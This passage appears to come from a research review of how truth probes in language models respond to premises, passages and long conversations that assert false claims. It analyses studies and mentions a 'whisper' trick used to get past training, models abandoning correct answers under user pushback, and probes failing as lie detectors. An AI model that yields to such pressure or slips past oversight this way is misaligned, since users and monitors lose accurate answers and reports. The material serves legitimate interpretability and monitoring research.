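The table gives average probabilities for Llama 2 7B on the science questions, at each probe's most accurate layer. The premises that the prompt contradicted were true.

| Probe and training data | Right answers, premises affirmed / denied | Wrong answers, premises affirmed / denied | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no premises | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
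| Difference of means, no premises | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| CCS, no premises | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CCR, no premises | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression, affirmed premises | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Difference of means, affirmed premises | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
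| CCS, affirmed premises | 0.86 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| CCR, affirmed premises | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.27 |

Denying the premises shrank the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers by at least half for every probe, and by much more for most, but right answers still scored higher on average. With logistic regression trained only on hypotheses, the average fell from 0.78 to 0.59 for right answers and rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for wrong ones.

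This is only modest evidence that the model kept relying on stored facts despite the contradicting premises. Some premises, like the one about the trunk, nearly restate the answer, while others only give background, such as the fact that fog consists of water droplets. A model could treat a background fact as false and still favour the right answer, because removing one reason for an answer doesn't make the answer false.

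The readout also responded to text that should have had no effect. For the logistic regression probe trained on hypotheses alone, random letters changed the score about as much as the real premises did (E1 was 1.04). In Llama 2 13B, the same kind of probe had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45. E1 and E2 ignore direction, so the random letters may have raised the scores of some answers and lowered others, whereas the real premises moved the scores of right and wrong answers apart. Training on hypotheses with premises lowered E1 and E2, but only to around half the size of the real effect.

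On the science questions, most probes for the 7B model had a low E3 and an E4 above 1, so their scores followed what the prompt asserted. On the picture descriptions, probes trained with premises showed the opposite pattern, with an E3 of 0.76 to 0.80 and an E4 of 0.28 to 0.38. Hypotheses that followed from a description scored about 0.8 even when the prompt called the description incorrect.

A low E4 is not enough to show that a stored fact has outweighed a claim. By the definitions above, it indicates a model that judges premises for itself, but here the model has no picture to check and so has no knowledge that could overrule the prompt. More likely, mentioning children in water raises the score of "The children are wet", and the word "incorrect" does too little to lower it again.

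### Where in the network the premise matters

Seven of the eight probes in the table were most accurate at a layer between 14 and 19. Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer where a probe was better than chance but unaffected by the premise, and found none in Llama 2 7B. Probes trained on hypotheses alone were less sensitive to premises than the others but still responded to them, so the experiment also found no direction that gave a truth readout independent of context.

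Instruction tuning also shifted the balance towards E4 errors in the later layers of OLMo-7B-Instruct, meaning that it mattered more whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, but all chat models have had instruction tuning.

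To test whether the truth direction plays a part in this process, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations while keeping the text the same. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they took the activations at the premise's last words, where the prompt calls it correct, and moved them backwards along the truth direction by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then scored the hypothesis along the same direction.

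Answers that followed from the premise became less probable, and answers that contradicted it became more probable. If the hypothesis had just inherited the shift, both would have moved in the same direction, so the model must have combined the altered premise with the relation between the sentences. The largest change was about ten percentage points. By comparison, rewriting the premise from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the probability of the right answers by 23 to 28 points in the same model, with three of the probes trained on premises. The truth direction at those words therefore seems to account for part of a premise's influence, and the rest presumably takes other routes.

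### When the direction itself turns

Schouten and colleagues hold a direction fixed and measure how far a sentence moves along it. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured whether the direction itself changes when a passage comes first. For each statement they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a passage. They copied the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, just before the reply. For a true statement, the supporting reply counts as true, and for a false one the refuting reply does. The truth vector of statement $k$ at a given layer is the difference between the two:

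$$v_k = a_{k,\text{True}} - a_{k,\text{False}}$$

With $v_{k,c}$ for the vector with a passage (context) and $v_{k,nc}$ for the vector without one, they calculated an angle and a relative magnitude:

$$\theta_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k,c} \cdot v_{k,nc}}{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\,\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert}\right), \qquad rm_k = \frac{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert^2}$$

An angle of 0° means that the passage did not change the direction, 90° that the two directions share no component, and 180° that the passage reversed the direction. A relative magnitude above 1 means that true and false replies lie further apart with the passage than without it. Because the formula squares the lengths, a value of 1.20 corresponds to a vector about 10% longer.

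Adarsh and colleagues averaged both measures over the statements in eight sets, which included fact-checks, film synopses and legal texts. In all four models tested (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B), the angle stayed near 90° in the early layers, probably because the models had not yet processed the statement's meaning. In Llama and Mistral, it then dropped sharply from around layer 9 to a low near layer 15. In the two smaller models, the drop started between layers 14 and 16 and reached its lowest point between layers 20 and 25. After that, the angle mostly levelled off in all four models.

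Passages that contradicted stored knowledge were among the exceptions. With these passages, the angle rose again in the later layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The statements came from ConflictQA, a dataset with one set of passages that contradict stored knowledge and another that agrees with it. Adarsh and colleagues compared both sets with five kinds of unhelpful text, including random characters and passages from other statements in the same set. The table shows how many degrees larger the final-layer angle was with the real passage than with the unhelpful text. A negative number means that the unhelpful text turned the vector further.

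| Model | Contradicting passage, compared with random characters / another statement's passage | Agreeing passage, compared with random characters / another statement's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4 / 13.0 | 2.0 / −10.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 15.0 / 12.5 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0 / −0.8 | −4.1 / −9.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.3 / 2.0 | −3.1 / −1.8 |

The difference between contradicting and agreeing passages is clear in the two larger models. In SmolLM it is small, and only the comparison with random Wikipedia paragraphs (4.9 degrees) remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Factors other than contradiction also turn the vector. In Mistral, passages from political fact-checks raised the angle by 18 to 21 degrees compared with unhelpful text, more than the contradicting passages did.

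Adarsh and colleagues' finding that conflicting passages cause larger geometric changes holds for the angle but not in general for the distance between true and false. In Llama's final layer, the relative magnitude of this distance was 1.20 with contradicting passages and 1.34 with agreeing ones. Mistral and Qwen also had slightly higher values with agreeing passages, and only SmolLM had a clearly higher value with contradicting ones (1.26 against 1.16).

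It is also uncertain how often the passages contradicted anything these models knew. The ConflictQA material came from GPT-4, a much larger model, and Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not know the facts involved.

### What the angle measures

Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the late rise reflects competition between stored and contextual knowledge, like the competition Jin and colleagues described between memory heads and context heads. But the two prompts behind each vector differ in what they tell the model to answer, so the vector may mostly encode that instruction, and the angle may not measure truth.

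The formula makes this problem worse. Let $s$ be the activation when the model is prompted for support and $r$ the activation when it is prompted for refutation. The truth vector is $s - r$ for a true statement and $r - s$ for a false one. Changing a statement's label therefore flips the sign of both the vector with the passage, $v_{k,c}$, and the vector without it, $v_{k,nc}$. Since $(-v_{k,c}) \cdot (-v_{k,nc}) = v_{k,c} \cdot v_{k,nc}$, the angle between them stays the same, and so does their relative magnitude. Adarsh and colleagues would have obtained the same angles with random labels.

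The vectors may still contain information about truth. If the model represents true and false replies differently, that difference would be part of $s - r$. In an appendix, Adarsh and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the same activations and tested them on the held-out fifth of the data. Accuracy often peaked in the middle layers, and the difference-of-means probe did reasonably well. Its direction is an average over many statements, so if half of them are true and half false, the instruction cancels out and a part that depends on truth remains. The probes are therefore fair evidence of a truth signal in these activations. But the angle is computed from each statement's own vector, which still contains the full instruction. Comparing the averaged directions with and without passages would be a better test.

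The steering experiment by Adarsh and colleagues also can't show whether the direction encodes more than the intended answer. They added the difference-of-means direction to the activations and counted how often the model's answer switched. With the best combination of layer and strength, it switched in nearly every case in Mistral, SmolLM and Llama. In Qwen, it switched in 11% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether there was a passage. Adding the direction changes which answer the model writes, but adding a direction that encoded only the intended answer would do so too.

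The choice of statements adds to the uncertainty, because Adarsh and colleagues kept only those for which the model obeyed all four prompts. When given a passage, Llama followed the instruction 51% of the time in the contradicting set and 41% of the time in the agreeing set, so the two sets of angles may come from rather different statements. The prompts also assigned the model a side to argue, which may not be the side it would have taken if asked.

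If the vectors do mostly encode truth, though, a passage that changed the model's verdict would push the angle towards 180°. Adarsh and colleagues describe no such reversal, but their averages could hide some. To use invented numbers, if a quarter of the statements went from 50° to 130° and the rest stayed at 50°, the average would rise by 20 degrees, about as much as Llama's did. The average would rise just as much if every angle increased by 20 degrees, so without the spread of individual angles we can't tell whether a contradicting passage changes a few verdicts completely or all of them slightly.

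### Probes trained on plain facts, tested on passages

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that a probe trained on bare facts often keeps working when a passage comes first, although it might fail if the passage turns the truth direction. They trained probes on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using short statements about animals, cities, chemical elements, inventors, Spanish words and general science. The probes classified statements about animals perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0). When they gave the network random weights, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

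Bao and colleagues then applied these probes to three tasks in which a text in the prompt supplies the answer: science questions with a supporting passage (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum). They report that the probes transferred to the multiple-choice questions and the summaries, and that accuracy generally improved when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples.

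The passages don't contradict stored facts, which weakens the case for the obvious interpretation that one direction covers both what the model knows and what a passage tells it. For example, one SciQ question asks for the name of compounds that accept electrons, and a model that knows the word "oxidants" could answer without reading anything. A probe that followed only stored facts or only the passage would also score well on such a question. The news summaries are a better test because a model is less likely to know the details of an article. However, the true summaries come from the original dataset and the false ones from a separate collection of hallucinated summaries, so differences in writing style may have helped the probes.

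An experiment would need passages containing false statements to separate the two explanations. Bao and colleagues came closest, using worked examples with wrong answers. They put five examples before each question from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the probes did almost equally well whether all five answers were correct or the last three were wrong. They conclude that the probes score the final question and answer, with the earlier ones serving as context. They connect this with Halawi and colleagues' finding that early layers are insensitive to wrong examples. The result shows that false text nearby need not make a probe much less accurate, but none of the wrong answers contradicted the fact under test. The same was true in the similar test by Burns and colleagues.

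Transfer also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Schouten and colleagues report most of their detailed figures for the same 7B model, and their probes had to handle sentences that the prompt called incorrect. They trained on both the "correct" and the "incorrect" version of each sentence, which makes the task easier, but some of the sensitivity to irrelevant text may still come from a weak model without a consistent truth direction. Their 13B results were not consistently better, so size alone doesn't remove the problem.

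*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that truth directions range from general ones to ones that work for only one kind of truth. It also finds that probes trained on factual statements fail to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe that works on a science passage may therefore fail when a user insists that Paris is in Italy and the model goes along. Training on all the kinds of truth together still produces a general direction.

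## How the truth readout moves over a conversation that asserts false claims

A conversation, unlike a single premise or passage, can build up a false claim over many turns, partly through replies attributed to the model itself. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such conversations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mostly using the open model Gemma 3 27B.

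### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues used two kinds of yes/no questions. Generic questions are unrelated to the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Topic questions are about the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, and the researchers filtered the results by hand.

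"Yes" is therefore correct about as often as "No". A long conversation may make a model more agreeable, but a model that said "Yes" to everything would still get about half the questions right, so a score far below half needs another explanation.

To take a readout, the researchers add a question to the conversation as a user message and write the model's reply for it, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They copy the residual stream vector at the answer token each time. The probe then scores both the correct and the incorrect answer, regardless of which one the model would have given. Tran, in contrast, applied a probe only to answers that the model produced.

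The probe is a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions, with the other 10% held out for testing. Its logit $\phi$ is the score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, so a logit above 0 means "more likely true than false". With $\phi_i^+$ for the logit of the correct answer to question $i$ and $\phi_i^-$ for that of the incorrect one, Lampinen and colleagues subtract the second from the first and add up the differences over all $n$ questions:

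$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\phi_i^+ - \phi_i^-\right)$$

Suppose a conversation insists for many turns that Paris is the capital of Italy. With invented logits, the margin for two questions might change like this:

| Question (correct answer) | Before: correct / incorrect | Difference | After: correct / incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris the capital of France? (Yes) | 3 / −2 | 5 | −1 / 1 | −2 |
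| Is Paris the capital of Italy? (No) | 2 / −2 | 4 | −2 / 1 | −3 |
| Margin | | 9 | | −5 |

The margin falls from 9 to −5 because the probe now gives the incorrect answer the higher score on both questions. But it would also be −5 if the first question kept its difference of 5 and the second dropped to −10, so a negative margin doesn't mean that the probe scores the incorrect answer higher on every question. Like AUROC, the margin doesn't reflect any change that affects both answers equally.

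### Opposite day

Before testing realistic conversations, Lampinen and colleagues tried a short prompt in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day and refusing to give opposite answers. In the two worked examples that follow, the model's answers are that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

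The first probe, trained on generic questions with nothing else in the prompt, separated correct from incorrect answers cleanly until the opposite-day instruction, which made the separation much worse. After the two examples, the probe's scores had reversed, rating incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. The scores of a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way.

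Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had picked up something closer to "the answer that is right to give here" than to truth. This seems more plausible than Gemma having come to treat the Earth as larger than the sun. With an empty prompt, the true answer and the answer called for are the same, so a probe can rely on either and look equally accurate, but on opposite day the two differ for every question.

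For the later experiments, the researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelling answers by whether they were true. This probe has to classify "No, sound can't travel through a vacuum" as true in both kinds of prompt, so it can't depend on which answer the prompt asks for. Other properties that happened to match truth in both kinds of prompt could still influence it.

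Repeating the opposite-day test on Qwen3 14B, a model from a different developer, produced the same reversals with more noise. Qwen was less reliable even with an empty prompt, answering 75% to 86% of the generic questions correctly. It got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right, about chance, so it could not be used for the longer conversations.

### Two replayed conversations

The first long conversation comes from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024). Murray Shanahan, a co-author of both papers, held it with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Lampinen and colleagues used part of the full exchange, which has 49 turns and about 43,000 words. Shanahan began by whispering that no one would see the reply if the model whispered too, a trick for getting past training that discourages certain subjects. When asked about its consciousness, Claude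 first said it was unsure whether it was conscious, but also claimed sensations that might be compared to feelings. The conversation then moved to wider philosophical and spiritual themes.

The second conversation is a role-play written by a language model. In it, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of the body in some Indian religious traditions, and ends by describing itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues added it to have a case with less ambiguous answers.

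The researchers gave Gemma both conversations as though they were its own chat history, although it had written neither, and changed the names to match. They took a readout at several points in each. In both conversations, the margin for the generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for the topic questions fell below zero.

Gemma's answers changed too. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly in each context.

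| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Neither always answering "Yes" nor guessing would produce the 0% score on chakras, because the correct answers are split between "Yes" and "No". Gemma had to answer every question incorrectly to get this score, and the probe also rated the wrong answers as true and the right ones as false. These conversations therefore give no sign that the readout keeps tracking the stored fact when the output goes along with the false claims.

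The change in the consciousness conversation was less complete, since Gemma still gave the answer labelled correct to 36.4% of the questions. All the percentages for these questions are multiples of 1/22, so there may be as few as 22 questions, in which case Gemma gave eight such answers. The margin adds all the questions together, so it can't show whether the probe still favoured the correct answer on those eight.

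Scored separately, both answers drifted towards non-factual in the consciousness conversation, which the margin hides because the shift is common to both. The reversal was still clear despite this drift. The simpler probe, trained without opposite-day prompts, gave similar results in both conversations, so the property that made it fail on opposite day probably did not cause the reversal on the topic questions.

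There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding that generic questions stayed stable. First, Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for each probe partly by how well it classified held-out generic questions after the conversation under study, which favoured layers where the probe still classified those questions correctly. Second, the generic questions include some about the model's identity, and accuracy on those fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation. The assistant claims to be a god in that conversation, which has some bearing on whether it is a language model, so the identity questions were not really unrelated to the topic.

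### Conversations held with the model itself

A script written elsewhere may contain replies that Gemma would never have produced. Lampinen and colleagues therefore reran the consciousness conversation on-policy, meaning that Gemma wrote its own replies. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies made it necessary. The readout for the topic questions reversed in a similar way. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on Gemma reading another model's words, although this was one conversation on one topic.

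Tran ran a much shorter on-policy test. Qwen2.5-7B answered a trivia question, and the user then said, just once, that the answer was wrong and offered a plausible but false one. The model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on 30 of 200 questions. On questions left out of its training, the AUROC of Tran's probe fell from 0.85 to 0.65 after the user's message. The probe distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones much less well, but it had not reversed.

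Tran also had Qwen label its current answer true or false. For answers that had gone from correct to incorrect, the probability it gave to "true" dropped by 0.85 on average. The AUROC of this self-assessment barely changed, from 0.85 before the push to 0.86 after. So in most of these cases, Qwen gave up a correct answer under pressure but still rated the replacement false when asked. This is much closer to compliance with the stored fact intact than the Gemma results are. The two studies differ in model, measurement, subject and conversation length, so the difference in results can't be attributed to length alone.

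### An argument, two stories and a confession

Lampinen and colleagues measured the readout during a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming that they are conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the readout for the consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. If the conversation had been gradually convincing the model, the readout should have moved in one direction and stayed there. Both sides' arguments remained in the context throughout, so their total content can't explain the swings. The most recent message might explain them, if each side had just made its case when the readout was taken. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a role from the effect of recent text.

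Explicit fiction changed the readout much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained one, written beforehand by Gemini 2.5 and edited by hand. A story about a civilisation hidden inside the sun hardly changed the readout. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed it somewhat more.

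Lampinen and colleagues conclude that models adapt more when a conversation gives them a role than when the text is openly fictional. The comparison supports this, but the stories and conversations also differ in other ways. A story takes up a single exchange, while in the conversations the assistant commits itself repeatedly. The sun story is also about other beings, while in the conversations the assistant makes claims about itself. A fairer test would put the same claims into a story and a conversation of equal length.

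The last of these variations added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies. In the scripted answer, the model criticises its earlier replies for reinforcing misleading ideas and gives examples. After this exchange, the margin on the topic questions moved much of the way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive again.

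The same exchange reduced the margin for generic questions, which the researchers had not expected. Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean less accurate answers. The researchers suggest that playing a model that admits to mistakes might make Gemma less confident about what it says next, but they didn't test this.

### Model size, layers and a probe without labels

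Among the smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12-billion-parameter model showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change on the topic questions. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, or its stored facts may be harder to override. Three sizes of one model family are too few to tell which explanation is right.

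In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe could not reliably classify even the generic questions up to about layer 24. When it became reliable, between layers 24 and 26, the reversal on the topic questions was already present. It persisted through the later layers, so the change was not confined to those near the output. The logit lens sometimes shows a stored answer ranking above its competitor in the middle layers and below it at the end. The probe results show no comparable stage at which the probe works and still favours the correct answer on the topic questions. A stored fact might survive in the earlier layers in a form that this probe can't detect.

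Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for finding a direction without labels. They ran it 100 times at the middle layer and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of the held-out generic questions correctly with an empty prompt. These directions usually did better than chance on the topic questions when the prompt was empty, but after the conversations they were often at or below chance, like the probes trained with labels.

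But they often fell below chance on the generic questions too. This makes their topic results harder to interpret, because a direction that fails on generic questions about the speed of sound as well as topic questions about chakras may no longer be measuring truth at all. The labelled probes' reversal on topic questions is worth taking seriously because those probes continued to classify the generic questions well.

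### Steering that reverses its effect

Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma by adding a direction to its activations. They could not use their probe's direction because it came from the answer token, where the answer is already fixed. Instead, they trained a separate direction on the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the correct reply to a generic question is "Yes" or "No".

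When the prompt was empty, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the topic questions, as intended. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "No". In the other case, the consciousness conversation, the effect was similar before and after. Testing the intervention only on short prompts, or even on the consciousness conversation, would therefore not have revealed this reversal.

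This experiment shows that a direction's effect on behaviour can depend on the conversation. It doesn't show that the reversed truth readout caused Gemma's false answers, since the direction it used came from a different token and predicts something else. Whether the probed representations help produce the answers remains untested.

### Role-play or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play interpretation, in which the model's representations change to suit the role it is playing at that moment, over a more fundamental change in its knowledge or beliefs. The argument between two models is their best evidence, because we wouldn't usually call something a belief if it changed with every message. The recovery after the self-critique also supports role-play, since one exchange could restore less if the conversation had overwritten the stored facts.

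They also count the similar results for replayed and on-policy conversations as evidence for role-play, since the representations change whether or not the model is writing the replies. This evidence seems weaker, because a belief account would also predict that a replayed script has an effect, just as a person can be persuaded by a book that someone else wrote. The incomplete recovery is a problem for the simplest role-play account, because a model that had fully taken on the critic's part should have rated the correct answers as more factual again. But the whole chakras conversation was still in its context, so it may have been responding to both parts at once.

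*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that persona prompts and in-context examples changed what a model says with little change in its truth readout. This suggests that playing a part is not enough to reverse the readout. Something else may matter in conversations where the readout does reverse, such as their length or the number of false replies attributed to the model.

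The readout may also move because what the probe measures has changed. Adarsh and colleagues found that adding a passage can change the direction of the truth vector, so a probe direction fitted on short prompts may misread statements after a long context. The stable results on generic questions show that the direction has not stopped working altogether, but it could still work for questions about sound in a vacuum and fail for questions about chakras. A different probe might also have stayed with the stored fact where this one reversed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on data that includes forced wrong answers, much as the opposite-day training data does. Their probe kept to the assistant's default belief under persona prompts, including on Gemma 3 27B, but they tested only single-turn conversations.

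Whether the model is playing a role or has come to believe the false claims matters little for monitoring, because in both cases the probe scores false answers as factual at the point in the conversation where the model gives them. The distinction matters more for correcting the problem. If a stored fact is still available under a different role, changing the role could recover it, as the self-critique partly did.

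### Claims about the model and claims about the world

When Lampinen and colleagues asked Gemma whether it experiences qualia, they had to decide which answer was factual, and they labeled the denial as correct. That label is defensible, since Shanahan and Singler see little argument or evidence for taking a language model's claims to consciousness seriously. But Shanahan and Singler also note that developers have trained some commercial models to strictly deny being conscious, while other models discuss the question more openly. Gemma's denial may reflect training in how an assistant should talk about itself more than anything it learned about the world. Even the opposite-day prompt left Gemma at 45.5% on these questions, compared with 11.8% on general facts.

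The word "you" can also change what a question is about. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of the model as playing a character who discusses its own consciousness. If the conversation has established a character that has experiences, "Do you experience qualia?" may be a question about that character, and "Yes" is the right answer within the fiction. The capital of France, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is being asked. A reversal on qualia may therefore reflect a change in who "you" refers to rather than a change in any stored fact.

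The chakras questions are a better test, though an imperfect one. Gemma answered only 77.8% of them correctly with an empty prompt, so its stored answers were less reliable than those about general science. The assistant also makes claims about itself in part of that conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few concepts and, because each conversation needs its own questions, only a small set of conversations. Asking a question might change the role the model is playing, which would affect every readout. They also haven't identified the mechanism behind the changes in the readouts.

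The evidence is most limited for well-known facts that a conversation directly contradicts. None of the conversations earnestly asserted something like Paris being the capital of Italy over many turns. The generic questions kept their margin, but neither long conversation disputed whether sound travels through a vacuum, so this doesn't show that the readout would stay stable if such facts were repeatedly denied. The story about life inside the sun contradicted ordinary knowledge, but it was openly fictional. Opposite day called for false answers to general questions and reversed the simple probe. The sturdier probe had opposite-day prompts in its training data, so its results there can't show how it would respond to an unfamiliar conversation.

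## Why more assertions should have more effect

Lampinen and colleagues tested long conversations in which false claims built up over many turns, but their experiments did not isolate the number of turns as the cause of the readout's reversal. Two theories give reasons to expect that the number matters. One starts from where true and false statements occur in training text, and the other treats every example in a prompt as evidence.

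### Why a model would learn to track falsehood

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the words that follow, and training rewards better prediction.

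Their evidence from real text is 71,274 event mentions from 2,913 news articles that annotators had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the mentions were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is weaker than it looks because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a strike did not take place would count as a "false" event.

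Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy version of such text to find out how training on it would affect a network. Each training example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, which are a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. If $x$ is "the capital of France", the correct attribute $g(x)$ is "Paris". A hidden variable $T$ determines whether the example is truthful. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the set $A$ of all attributes. The two subjects are unrelated, so the first pair helps to predict $y'$ only by giving evidence about $T$.

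A model that ignores $T$ can do no better than to give the correct second attribute the same probability every time:

$$P\big(y' = g(x')\big) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

A model that infers $T$ can predict with certainty after a true pair and spread its probability after a false one. When $A$ is large, this improves prediction by $-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$ bits per example. The improvement is one bit if half the examples are truthful and 0.08 bits if 99% are, so tracking truth still helps slightly when falsehoods are rare.

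One attention layer is enough to do this. In the simplest version, the layer averages what it has learned about each earlier token. For a subject, it adds the expected attribute and subtracts the subject itself. For an attribute, it adds the subject to which that attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute. Together, the first pair contributes

$$\big(\alpha_2\, e_{s(y)} - \alpha_1\, e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1\, u_{g(x)} - \beta_2\, u_y\big)$$

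Here $e$ stands for input vectors, $u$ for output vectors, and $s(y)$ for the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. If the pair is "the capital of France" and "Paris", the first two terms point in opposite directions, as do the last two, so most of the sum cancels. If the attribute is "Rome", the terms involve France, Italy, Paris and Rome separately, so nothing cancels and the sum is a longer vector.

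The network then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, a step called layer normalisation. A false first pair makes a longer contribution to the vector than a true one, so the rescaling shrinks the prediction about the second subject more and the model is less confident. The rescaling also turns a difference in length into a difference along one direction, which a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without this step, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at the first attribute in their network.

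A network trained with 512 subjects and $\rho = 0.99$ memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in stored facts that followed a false pair.

### After a run of false statements

In the toy data, a false pair can occur only when $T$ is false, so a single one lowers the ideal probability of the correct second attribute to 1 in 512, and more false pairs would not lower it further. Repetition matters only if the link between statements is looser, as it is in real text.

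Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of pages are unreliable, and that a statement is false half the time on those pages and 5% of the time on the others. Each false statement on a page then multiplies the odds that the page is unreliable by ten. The probability that it is unreliable rises from 1% to 9% after one false statement, 50% after two and 91% after three.

This account predicts that a language model will become less confident in the stored fact, but not that it will adopt a particular false alternative, because the toy model's false attributes are random. The account also depends on the false statements being different from each other, since ten different errors are much stronger evidence about a page's reliability than "Paris is the capital of Italy" written ten times.

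Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3 8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a difference-of-means truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Both experiments measured the model's answers. They support the idea that false context weakens recall, but comparing two false sentences with two true ones doesn't show how the effect grows with the number of false sentences.

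A separate test on Pythia-6.9B did measure activations. Each prompt contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. A linear probe on the activations at the last statement distinguished the two kinds of context with an AUROC of 0.83 at the end of the model's training, compared with 0.47 after 1,000 training steps. The activations therefore contain information about whether the earlier statements were true, in addition to any information about the last statement itself.

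An ordinary truth probe could pick up part of that signal. If so, a run of false claims might lower its scores for all later statements, including true ones. A uniform drop would not change AUROC or the margin that Lampinen and colleagues used. The toy mechanism may not apply to large models, since Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia.

### Adding evidence to a prior

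Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a more general account. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. They treat it as Bayesian inference, in which a model starts with a prior (how strongly it favours each pattern before any examples) and adds evidence from each example. On a logarithmic scale, prior and evidence simply add up:

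$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

- $c$ is the pattern that the examples follow, $c'$ is every alternative to it, and $x$ is the prompt.
- $b$ is the log of the prior odds, which is negative if the model starts out against the pattern.
- $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ scales how much evidence they provide.
- $\alpha$ is a discount for quantity. At 0 every example counts equally, and at values between 0 and 1 each new example adds less than the one before.
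- $m$ is the strength of any steering vector added to the activations, and $a$ is its effect per unit.

The sigmoid of the right-hand side gives the probability of an answer that fits the pattern. The two sides are level at

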